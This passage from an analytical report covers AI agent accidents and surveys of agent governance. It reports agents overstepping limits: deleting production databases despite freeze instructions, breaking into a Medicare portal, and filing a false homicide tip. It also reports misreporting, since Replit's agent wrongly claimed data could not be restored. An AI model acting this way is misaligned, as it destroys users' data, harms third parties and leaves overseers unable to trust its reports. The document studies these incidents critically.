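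Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirmed that the agent found the token and used it to delete the database. Crane wrote that every Railway token could do everything and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replied that Railway already had tokens limited to a single project and that the one the agent found had the widest access possible, though he conceded that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious.

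Both may be partly right. A project token limits software to one project, but Crane also wanted tokens that limited what the software could do within it. He needed his token to manage the web addresses of PocketOS's own services, so even a token limited to the project containing those services might have been able to delete its database.

The two accounts also differ because Crane wrote his before he knew whether the data would be recovered. Railway kept separate disaster backups at another site, and the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. On April 27, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). PocketOS got everything back within about three days, but its customers had already spent a Saturday without the data.

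A person who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it. Railway had built that protection for people using the website, so when software sent the request, the deletion took effect at once. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both kinds of request.

ICAEW, a British accountancy body, reports that Crane was monitoring the agent when it deleted the data and could do nothing about it. He alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. The case for oversight in small firms relies on supervisors like him. His knowledge of the business helped in rebuilding the bookings, but he didn't know what his own token could do. The agent also had written rules against running destructive commands unless someone asked for them. Crane concluded, much as Zhu had in proposing temporary leases for agents, that the limits have to be built into the systems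 an agent uses.

### The Replit database

Nine months earlier, in July 2025, another founder, Jason Lemkin, was trying out Replit, a service whose agent writes apps from descriptions in ordinary language. Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people who build software businesses. After nine days of work, the agent deleted a database with records of 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Lemkin got the database back.

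Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and, according to SaaStr, repeated it eleven times in capital letters. Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, so the warnings were only instructions to the model. More importantly, the app used a single database for both testing and live use, which SaaStr admits it never suspected. A professional developer would probably have checked, but Replit was selling to people who weren't developers.

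The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. He recovered it manually, as Fortune (2025) reported, and later said he should have challenged the agent's claim. If he had believed it, he might have started over while a good copy still existed.

An agent's account of its own accident may be unreliable. When Crane asked Cursor's agent why it had deleted the database, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken, and Crane presented the list as a confession. But a model answering such a question is writing new text, which may not match what caused the deletion. The logs and the hosting company's staff are better sources, though a founder with no engineer to read the logs may have only the agent to ask.

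Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive announced separate databases for testing and live use, easier restoration, and a planning mode in which the agent can't change anything. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze, but the separate databases would have kept the live data out of the agent's reach.

In both cases, the most important repair came from the vendor. Railway's delay and Replit's separate databases protect every customer, including those who never heard of the accidents, whereas the lessons a large company learns usually stay inside it. Small firms are therefore less isolated than one might expect from their headcount. This depends on their vendors responding, and both of these founders had complained to a large audience.

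### A television season with no backup

The third case may not involve an agent. In October 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed *The Challenge*, a competition show, about a month before its premiere. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) relayed an account from the newspaper Aftonbladet, whose unnamed sources said that the production company had given an AI agent access to the server holding the finished season, and that the agent had deleted all of it. TV4 confirmed a technical breakdown but said it knew nothing about AI being involved.

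After an investigation, TV4 blamed "the human factor", according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. That phrase could describe someone giving an agent too much access, much as Amazon called its own cloud interruption "user error". But TV4 has ruled out AI, and nobody has published evidence that would settle the matter.

It is undisputed that the backup failed but the raw footage survived, so the editors had to cut the whole season again. Prada (2026) reported in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season* that the premiere moved to 2027. If the backup had worked, it would hardly have mattered who or what deleted the first edit.

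It is also unclear whether the production counts as small. Aftonbladet's sources said several hundred people would have to keep working on the programme, but that figure could include freelancers and contractors, and the production company's own headcount isn't public.

### A Medicare portal and a murder tip

The two best-documented cases at large organizations involve companies that develop AI models. Both companies were using agents internally for testing or research, whereas Amazon was using one to run its own business. In both cases, the agents acted on websites that belonged to someone else.

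Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament. It retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information, or deleted anything.

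The documents allow an unusually exact timeline:

| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
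| September 19 | The prime minister's office has been told by about this date | 92 |

OpenAI did not record the breach until nearly two-thirds of the 83 days before the email had passed. It found the breach in a retrospective review of billions of training and test runs. Only software can search that many runs, and someone has to tell the software what to look for. OpenAI started looking after a separate incident in July involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). Without that incident, OpenAI might have found the breach even later.

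OpenAI chose to wait the other 29 days. It said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, but that it should have shared its early findings sooner. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticized OpenAI's response.

Services Australia, also a large organization, had a security centre staffed day and night, but it learned of the breach from an email that OpenAI sent to an inbox for tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and read the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. A small firm could easily have missed such an email for longer, but it would not have needed the nine days that Services Australia took to tell the person in charge.

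The second case began on July 18, 2026, when Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in a form suggesting that it might have information about a killing. The police first heard of this 81 days later, on October 7, when Anthropic told them, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

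The police then found the tip in the site's records. It had been marked as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to investigators, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behavior less likely. It also notified the government agencies affected by this and similar incidents. Saved copies of the web pages would have been safer than the live ones for a task like this.

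### Comparing the cases

| | PocketOS | Replit | TV season | Medicare portal | Murder tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who started the agent | The company | The founder | Disputed | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| What it could reach | Live data, through a forgotten token | One database for testing and live use | Allegedly the finished edit | Outside websites | Outside websites |
| Most useful missing safeguard | A delay on deletions | Separate databases | A working backup | Prompt review of its actions | Copies of the web pages |
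| Noticed after | 10 minutes at most | Unknown, but soon | Unknown | About 8 weeks | 81 days at most |
| Recovery | Complete in about 3 days | Complete | A new edit over several months | Repairs to the portal | None needed |
| Main change afterwards | Railway delays all deletions | Replit separates databases | Unknown | A government review | New training for the model |

In the four undisputed cases, an authorized person started the agent, so requiring staff to get permission to use agents would have prevented none of them. The damage resulted from what the agent could access once it was running. Most of the missing safeguards would also have cost little. Even a two-person firm can keep a backup with another company and ask a vendor whether the test and live databases are separate.

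The founders noticed the damage weeks sooner, but their agents had destroyed the founders' own data, which is hard to overlook. The agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had acted on other people's websites while the companies' own systems kept working. Amazon's cloud interruption affected a tool that customers were using, so it could hardly have gone unnoticed for eight weeks at a company of any size. Separating the effect of firm size from the effect of the kind of damage would require a case in which a small firm's agent intruded on someone else's website. Such cases may well have happened without the firm finding out.

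Noticing quickly also helps little unless the action can still be undone. Crane noticed after ten minutes, far too late for a deletion that took nine seconds, but with a 48-hour delay he would have had nearly two days left to act. The same delay would not help a firm that takes eight weeks to notice. A large company that reviews its agents' work after the fact therefore needs to keep old copies for months, while a founder who checks every day can manage with a few days' worth.

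PocketOS and SaaStr are counterexamples to the prediction that small firms recover worse, since both got all their data back. The television production had the worst recovery of all, so it may be a third counterexample if it was a large one. But PocketOS also supports the prediction in one way, because it depended entirely on Railway and its founder waited more than 30 hours without learning whether recovery was possible. A retailer with its own database engineers could have started restoring on Friday evening if they had kept a copy elsewhere.

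The evidence that large firms limit the damage is weak. The murder tip did little harm because it was marked as spam at the receiving end, which was not Anthropic's doing. OpenAI's agent apparently touched no patient records, but it had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public models, so luck may be as good an explanation as good design.

Large organizations disclosed incidents later. OpenAI waited four weeks after recording the breach, and the public learned of an agent's involvement in Amazon's cloud interruption from anonymous employees two months after the event. Crane posted within minutes, but he was a victim asking for help, and he blamed two vendors. OpenAI had to admit that its own agent had broken into a government system, in a statement that lawyers and ministers would read closely. A founder in that position might also wait four weeks or say nothing.

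### Which accidents become public

A few cases can show how accidents happen, but not how often. Crane had a practical reason to go public, since posting on X was a quick way to reach Railway's chief executive. A large customer is more likely to have a contract that names someone to call. It can get its data back without going public, and its employees may risk their jobs if they discuss the incident publicly.

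Firms that recover easily also have less reason to write about what happened. If Crane had restored a backup from that morning, the disruption would have been minor and probably nobody would have read about it. Public cases at small firms should therefore look worse than typical ones. On the other hand, founders with many followers may get unusually quick help from vendors, so their recoveries may look better than those of small firms whose founders have few followers.

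How much the public learns about an incident depends partly on who was involved. National news organizations covered the murder tip, a single web form that no investigator read, because Anthropic is famous and the form concerned a homicide. If a ten-person company's agent had sent the same form, it would still be in the spam records. The Medicare timeline is detailed because the victim was a public body and a senator asked for its emails. A private company would not have to publish its emails if an agent entered its portal.

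The number of agents is missing as well, and without it nobody can turn a count of accidents into a rate. The figures below are invented. They start from 30 public accidents at small firms and 10 at large ones, and assume that small firms' accidents are ten times as likely to become public:

| | Small firms | Large firms |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents that became public | 30 | 10 |
| Share of accidents that become public | 5% | 0.5% |
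| All accidents | 600 | 2,000 |
| Accidents per 100 agents, if small firms run 50,000 agents and large firms 1 million | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| The same, if large firms run only 100,000 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

Under the first assumption about agents, small firms have six times the accident rate of large ones. Under the second, they have a lower rate, even though the public cases are the same. Nobody knows what share of accidents becomes public or how many agents there are, so the public record fits either ranking.

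### Collections of incidents

Collecting more cases reduces the influence of any one story, but a collection made from public reports inherits their biases. The AI Incident Database, which accepts reports from the public, covers both founders' accidents. AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* lists the company as a harmed party, and AI Incident Database's *Railway API* lists Railway's software interface as a system involved in the PocketOS deletion. Sorting entries by the organizations and systems involved helps show whether a vendor has had trouble before. To compare small firms with large ones, a researcher would also need each firm's headcount at the time, which is easy to find for Amazon but often has to be guessed for a small private company.

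The researcher would also have to decide which company to assign each accident to. Railway and Replit were vendors, PocketOS and SaaStr were users, and Anthropic had built the model that Cursor was running. The PocketOS deletion would count as a large-company accident if assigned to Anthropic, but a small-company one if assigned to PocketOS. The deployer is the right choice for a question about oversight, but a collection that files each case under every company involved would put the deletion in both groups.

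Early reports can also stay in use after later information corrects them. The AI-written summary in *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. Euronews (2026) also reported an outage of more than 30 hours. In Crane's post, the 30 hours refers to how long he had waited for an answer about recovery. By then his customers were working again with the old backup, and Railway later recovered the rest of the data. Anyone who used the summary to rate the accident's severity would record a temporary data loss as permanent.

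Reporting on the Swedish case changed even more within a week. Örn's headline of October 14 stated as fact that an AI agent had deleted the season. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) posed the claim as a question the same day, and by October 19 the trade publication TVBEurope had published Priestley's *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (2026). Whether a collection of such cases includes this one depends on when someone filed it and whether anyone checked the later reports.

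A larger set, *Agent-Inflicted Damage* by the security company Cyera, covers 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Leaving out attacks makes the set more relevant to oversight, because a firm can't blame these accidents on hackers. But Cyera sells software for monitoring and restricting agents, including a product called Agent Guardian, so it benefits if buyers think such accidents are common. It also had to decide what counts as damage, and a broader definition would produce a longer list. A deleted database clearly counts, but a deleted draft that someone restored a minute later may not.

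Even if all 188 cases are sound and the list is complete, the number is hard to interpret without knowing how many agents were in use. The accident rate would be nearly 2% among 10,000 agents, which should worry any buyer, but about 0.02% among a million.

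## What firms of different sizes say they do to govern agents

Publicly known accidents can't show how most firms supervise their agents, so researchers also survey the firms. The surveys measure three things that are easy to confuse: whether a firm has a policy, such as requiring every agent to be registered; whether it can see what is running, so that someone could list every agent today; and whether it can act on what it sees, by checking an agent's work or shutting down one that nobody approved. The owner of a shop with three agents may see and check all of them without a policy, while a large retailer with a forty-page policy may not know what its regional offices are running.

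Almost all large companies say they have a policy, but far fewer say they can watch or stop all their agents. Small firms put less in writing. In one of the few surveys that asked firms of very different sizes the same question, the smallest firms said they checked AI's work as often as the largest did.

### A possible dip among mid-sized firms

In that British survey, from early 2025, DSIT asked 700 businesses that used AI how much human input or checking they applied to its output. The share reporting "significant" or "some" checking was 87% among both micro firms (five to nine staff) and large firms, but 77% among mid-sized firms (50 to 249 staff). Most of the remaining mid-sized firms probably did a little, since only 2% of all businesses using AI reported none.

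Mid-sized firms may have outgrown personal supervision without yet building formal oversight. The owner of a seven-person firm can read most of what goes out, and a firm of 5,000 can pay people to check it. In a firm of 120, the owner is in meetings all day, and checking the AI's work may be nobody's job. American workplaces of about this size also had the highest injury rates, although those figures had their own problems.

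Differences in what firms use AI for may also explain some of the dip in checking among mid-sized firms, but not all of it. Micro firms use AI mostly to create content, such as blog posts, which somebody usually reads before publishing. Of the mid-sized firms that used or planned to use AI, 58% named automation, where the output may go straight into another system. But the figure was 75% for large firms, and they reported as much checking as micro firms.

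The dip among mid-sized firms may be due to chance. Applying DSIT's adoption rates to its interview counts suggests that the 700 AI users included roughly 200 micro, 140 mid-sized and 115 large firms. With groups that small, the ten-point gap has a margin of error of about eight points against micro firms and nine against large ones. The gap slightly exceeds both margins, but DSIT compared firms by size on dozens of questions, so a few gaps this large will appear by chance.

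Firms with 10 to 49 staff probably fell between micro and mid-sized ones, because the average for all AI users was 84% and mid-sized firms are too rare to have lowered it that much on their own. If so, checking declines as firms grow and rises again once they are large, which would fit with firms becoming too big for their owners to watch closely.

These answers provide little evidence about how firms oversee agents, because only 7% of the AI users had any. Someone who proofreads an AI-written newsletter is checking AI's output but may not know how to supervise software that can delete orders. The answers also came from whoever was in charge of technology. In a micro firm that person may do the checking, while in a mid-sized firm they are describing what they think their colleagues do.

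DSIT's follow-up interviews suggest that "checking" was usually informal. Most firms left it to whoever had used the AI, and only a few had a set procedure, typically a checklist. An interviewee at a large firm in the manufacturing and energy group said the firm's time-saving tasks with ChatGPT needed no oversight. Large firms worried most about data security, while smaller ones worried about accuracy. One micro retailer complained that AI often made mistakes in replies to customers, which caused trouble with refunds.

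### How many firms have a policy?

The accounting and consulting firm EY surveyed 202 senior AI decision-makers at American public companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. EY (2026) announced the results in September under a headline about a "governance gap". Even so, 98% of the companies had a formal AI policy, according to *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026), a summary by an adviser on AI governance. In a survey by the security company Delinea, 99.7% of IT and security leaders said their organization had a formal policy on what data AI tools and agents may access, according to *Survey Identifies Data Governance Enforcement Gap for Agentic AI Tools* (THE Journal, 2026).

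Other surveys found far fewer organizations with AI policies. AI Data & Analytics Network's *Less than half of businesses have an AI governance policy* covers a poll of more than 200 professionals, in which 43% of organizations had such a policy and 29% had none. Accounting Today's *Many expect to use AI agents* cites a survey by the accounting firm EisnerAmper, in which 36.2% of respondents said their company had an AI policy and 22% said their company monitored AI use.

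Some of the difference comes from who answered. Large public companies have auditors and regulators to satisfy, and a senior AI decision-maker has probably written or approved the policy. An ordinary employee may not know that a policy exists, which suggests that it may be ineffective.

An AI policy may also have little to do with agents. One that only forbids staff to paste customer data into a chatbot, for example, won't help anyone decide how large a refund an agent may issue. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* reports that 91% of EY's 202 companies used agents, and that 49% of those had not tailored their governance framework to agents. About 45% of all the companies were therefore using agents without a framework tailored to them.

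In an earlier survey, EY (2025) found that two-thirds of companies let employees build or deploy agents themselves in some form, and that 60% of those companies had organization-wide policies for it. EY also asked top executives to identify the right controls for five AI risks. On average, only 12% of executives answered correctly, and 11% of chief risk officers did. These figures depend on which answers EY counted as correct, but they raise doubts about how much the people responsible for these policies know about the risks.

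In DSIT's interviews, very few firms of any size had internal guidelines on responsible AI use, though larger firms were more likely to have them or be writing them. Micro firms still didn't report less checking than large ones, which suggests that having a policy is not a good guide to how much checking people do.

### Finding agents that nobody approved

According to Neely, 26% of the companies in EY's September survey could not detect unauthorized agents in their systems. Dataconomy reports that in another survey, of 235 security leaders at large enterprises, 92% said their organizations lacked full visibility of their "AI identities", roughly the accounts and credentials that AI systems use. Both results can be right, because a company that knows about 95 of its 100 agents lacks full visibility, but its security chief may still reasonably say that it can detect unauthorized ones.

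Three-quarters of those security leaders had also found unauthorized AI tools running with credentials or elevated access that nobody was monitoring. Saviynt, which sells software for managing such access, co-produced the survey.

The best figures on small firms come from Pax8, an American marketplace that sells AI and cloud software to them through IT contractors. It surveyed 1,150 leaders of firms with 5 to 499 employees in four countries. As IT Business Net's *Pax8 Research Finds Small Businesses Are Building AI Faster* (2026) reports, 35% of the firms using AI had found tools, workflows or agents running without approval in the previous six months. The rate varied a great deal by country, according to Constantin (2026), in *Shadow AI found in 35% of small businesses using AI*:

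| Share of small firms using AI | Sweden | United States | United Kingdom | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regularly use AI they built themselves | 76% | 81% | 54% | 52% |
| Found unapproved AI in the past six months | 55% | 42% | 24% | 19% |

Swedish firms were the most likely to report finding unapproved AI, but they may have been better at looking for it. Sweden also had the highest rate of formal, documented review of AI built in-house, at 45%, while Britain had the lowest, at 23%. If 60% of firms in each country had unapproved AI, and 92% of those firms in Sweden found it but only 40% in Britain did, the survey would produce almost exactly the figures in the table. Swedish firms also build more of their own AI, so they may really have more to find. The survey can't separate the two explanations, and a firm that has found no unapproved AI may be well run or may not have looked.

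The gap between Pax8's 35% and the three-quarters of large enterprises also doesn't show that small firms control AI tools better. A larger firm has more employees who might install something. The security leaders were also describing tools with credentials or elevated access, while Pax8 counted any unapproved AI tool, which could include a chatbot used only for writing.

One easy way for a small firm to find a forgotten agent is to check its AI bills, because the agent's charges will appear there if it is still running. Among Pax8's respondents that had paid for AI in the past year, 49% had received at least one bill higher than they expected. Checking bills works only if the agent runs on the firm's account and not on an employee's own subscription.

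### Checking, stopping and skipping the process

Pax8 asked American firms that build their own AI how they review it. Of these firms, 36% said they had a formal, documented review, and another 41% said they reviewed consistently but didn't document it. A researcher who counted documents would group the 41% with firms that do no review, although an owner who tries out every new agent herself may be more thorough than a committee. But without a record, whoever takes over if she is ill for a month won't know what she looked for, and an outside accountant can't confirm that she reviewed the agents.

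The survey also gives a rough idea of how much time small firms have for checking AI's work. Of the decision-makers, 55% spent three or more hours a week reviewing, editing or fact-checking it, and 7% spent ten or more. At the earlier example's rate of half an hour per agent per working day, three hours a week would cover one agent and ten hours would cover four. Much of this time probably goes into editing text, which leaves less for agents.

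Large organizations have more people to oversee agents, but many don't supervise them continuously. EY and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 1,754 senior leaders in business and government and published the results in December 2026. According to EconoTimes, 52% said they had real-time oversight of most or all of their agents, and 65% said they could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately. In Delinea's survey, about 51% of leaders said their organization checked AI access against its policies in real time, half as many as said it had such policies.

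Permissions are also often too broad. *Survey finds AI access controls lag behind confidence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a survey of 202 IT and security leaders at organizations with at least 1,000 employees. Only 33% gave agents *least-privilege access*, meaning no more access than the task requires. PocketOS's token had the same problem, so evidently both small and large companies make this mistake.

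Some large companies also deny their ethics and governance leaders the power to halt unsafe AI projects. EY (2026) polled 500 leaders at technology companies with 5,000 or more employees, and Quinn reports in *Are Tech Leaders Prioritising AI Speed Over Safety?* that only half of the firms grant this power. In the same poll, 85% of respondents agreed that reaching the market quickly mattered more than vetting AI exhaustively, so large size evidently doesn't make a company cautious.

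Firms that have a governance process sometimes bypass it. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that in EY's September survey, 47% of AI decision-makers knew their organization had done so to deploy AI faster. This is worrying, but the figure doesn't distinguish a company that skipped one review out of 500 from one that skips most of them. It also can't be used to compare large firms with small ones, because a small firm with no governance process has nothing to bypass.

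The survey also covered formal assurance reviews, which are checks of an agent or other AI system before the company uses it. Neely reports that 92% of the organizations using these reviews had found problems, and that the reviews had changed deployment decisions. That would make them more useful than the approval boards in Britain's financial sector, some of which had never rejected a major change.

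But the 92% refers to organizations, and most large ones carry out many reviews. If each review had a 10% chance of finding a problem, a company that did 24 would have a 92% chance of finding at least one. EY also sells assurance services. Even so, a review that changes a decision is better evidence of oversight than a policy, because somebody had to act on the review.

### Do better controls lead to bolder use?

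In EY's December survey, only 6% of organizations, or about 105 of 1,754, had what EY calls an "agentic chain of control", meaning monitoring, detection and recovery for most or all agents. In the same survey, 41% of organizations let agents make or approve material business decisions, 21% let them start financial transactions, and 19% let them sign and execute contracts.

Among organizations that had seen an agent take an incorrect action, 77% of those with the full set of controls said they had stopped every such action from taking effect, compared with 62% of the others. The 15-percentage-point gap is probably too large to be chance, even with such a small group. It may also understate the benefit of the controls, because an organization that monitors few of its agents won't notice every incorrect action and so can't know that it stopped them all. But leaders who say they have every control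 may also be more inclined to say they stopped every incorrect action.

The organizations with full controls were also more willing to let agents act alone. 54% would let agents handle financial transactions without prior human approval, compared with 33% of the others. For regulatory filings, the figures were 46% and 24%. This may be sensible, because an organization that can detect and reverse a bad payment has less need to approve payments in advance. But it also fits Scott Sagan's warning that managers who feel well protected take more risks. These organizations will end up safer only if their controls improve faster than their ambitions for agents grow, which the survey didn't measure.

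### Incidents that firms report

How many firms report an incident depends largely on what the survey counts as one:

| Respondents | What counted | Share reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Large American public companies | An AI incident with material negative effects | 36% |
| Technology companies with 5,000 or more staff | A confirmed or suspected leak of sensitive data through staff's unauthorized use of AI tools | 45% |
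| Organizations in a Delinea survey | At least one AI-related incident in a year | 84% |
| Business and government organizations worldwide | At least one agent problem or near miss in a year that needed intervention or remediation | 99% |

The 36% comes from Neely's summary, the 45% from CIO Dive, and the 84% from THE Journal's *Survey Finds 84% of Organizations Reported at Least One AI-Related Incident* (2026). The 99% is the headline figure from EY and Oxford Economics, who did not ask how serious the problems were, so it might include an agent that tried to refund $60, hit its $50 cap and needed a person to finish the job. Reporting many near misses can also be a good sign, because someone has to be watching to notice them.

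The 36% is the most useful of these figures for judging harm, but it is a share of companies, and a company with more agents has more chances of an accident. If each agent independently had a 0.1% chance of causing a harmful incident, a company with 450 agents would have a 36% chance of at least one incident. A company with four agents would have a 0.4% chance, even if it supervised each agent no better.

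### Who pays for the surveys and who answers them

Most of these surveys come from companies that sell a remedy for the problem they describe. Delinea, Saviynt and Cequence, which co-produced the survey on least-privilege access, sell security products, and EY and Deloitte sell advice. Pax8's press release concludes that small businesses need "trusted partners", and Pax8 sells through such partners. Sponsors choose the questions and decide which answers go into the headline, though this doesn't make the figures false.

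The wording of a survey question can change how prepared firms appear for an AI audit. In a survey by the audit firm Schellman, 74% of respondents thought their organization could pass one (O'Bannon, 2026, *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI*), though according to the headline only 27% were actually ready. The accounting and advisory firm Grant Thornton found that 78% of nearly 1,000 senior American business leaders lacked full confidence that they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance. These results are compatible, because a leader who thinks her company would probably pass counts in both the 74% and the 78%.

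*87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, more than half of whom said their AI could act on its own. A manager can easily agree that controls need to work better whether the firm's current ones are terrible or excellent, and a conscientious manager may be the most likely to agree.

Deloitte surveyed 3,235 IT and business leaders in 24 countries and found that 21% thought their organization had a "mature" governance model for agents. Deloitte says the rest lack controls such as clear limits on what an agent may decide alone, real-time monitoring and records of everything an agent did. But it sets no threshold for maturity, so a founder with a refund cap and a log file may say yes while a bank's risk officer with all of these controls says no because she knows where the gaps are. Respondents also expected agent use to grow quickly,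 with 74% foreseeing at least moderate use by 2027, so an organization that is mature now may not be by then.

The IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, surveyed its own members for *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025* (Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde, 2025). More than 600 people in 45 countries answered its 74 questions between April and June 2025. Members are a good source on how organizations divide up governance work but a poor one on small firms, since a ten-person firm is unlikely to employ a privacy professional. Jones and colleagues also argue that effective governance may speed up innovation instead of slowing it. That fits the British finding that better-managed firms were more likely to use AI, though people who work in governance have an obvious reason to favor this view.

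DSIT had no product to sell, although it commissioned its survey to support a government plan for wider use of AI. Its telephone sample also resembled ordinary businesses more closely than any of the online panels did, but only 9% of the firms called completed an interview. More importantly for comparing sizes, DSIT asked micro and large firms the same question. Pax8 excluded firms with 500 or more employees, and EY's September survey excluded those with revenue below $1 billion, so the two surveys cannot be used together to compare small firms with large ones.

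### A survey that could compare firms fairly

A better survey would draw firms at random from a business register and ask firms of every size the same questions. It would need about 230 firms in each size class to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of ten points, like the one between 77% and 87%. In 2025, finding 230 mid-sized British firms that used agents would have taken about 14,000 interviews, assuming that 23% of mid-sized firms used AI and 7% of those used agents. AI use among British businesses doubled over the following year, so such firms are getting easier to find.

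A survey of how firms govern agents should ask about events instead of opinions. An interviewer could have the firm list its agents, pick one at random, and ask who is responsible for it, when someone last read its log, and when a review last changed what the agent was allowed to do. An owner who keeps no records could answer these questions as easily as a risk department could, and neither would get credit for a policy that nobody uses.

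Researchers could then check the answers at a smaller group of firms. They could compare each firm's list of agents with the accounts that can change records or send payments, to find agents the firm had missed. They could also time how long an employee takes to stop a harmless agent, which would show how many of the 65% who say they can do this immediately are right.

The survey should also record how many agents each firm had a year earlier, so that the effect of fast growth isn't mistaken for an effect of size. A second interview twelve months later could ask about incidents that cost more than a fixed share of revenue, say 0.1%. That would be $400 for a shop with $400,000 in revenue and $1 million for a company with $1 billion. Dividing the number of incidents by the number of agents would give an incident rate for each size of firm.
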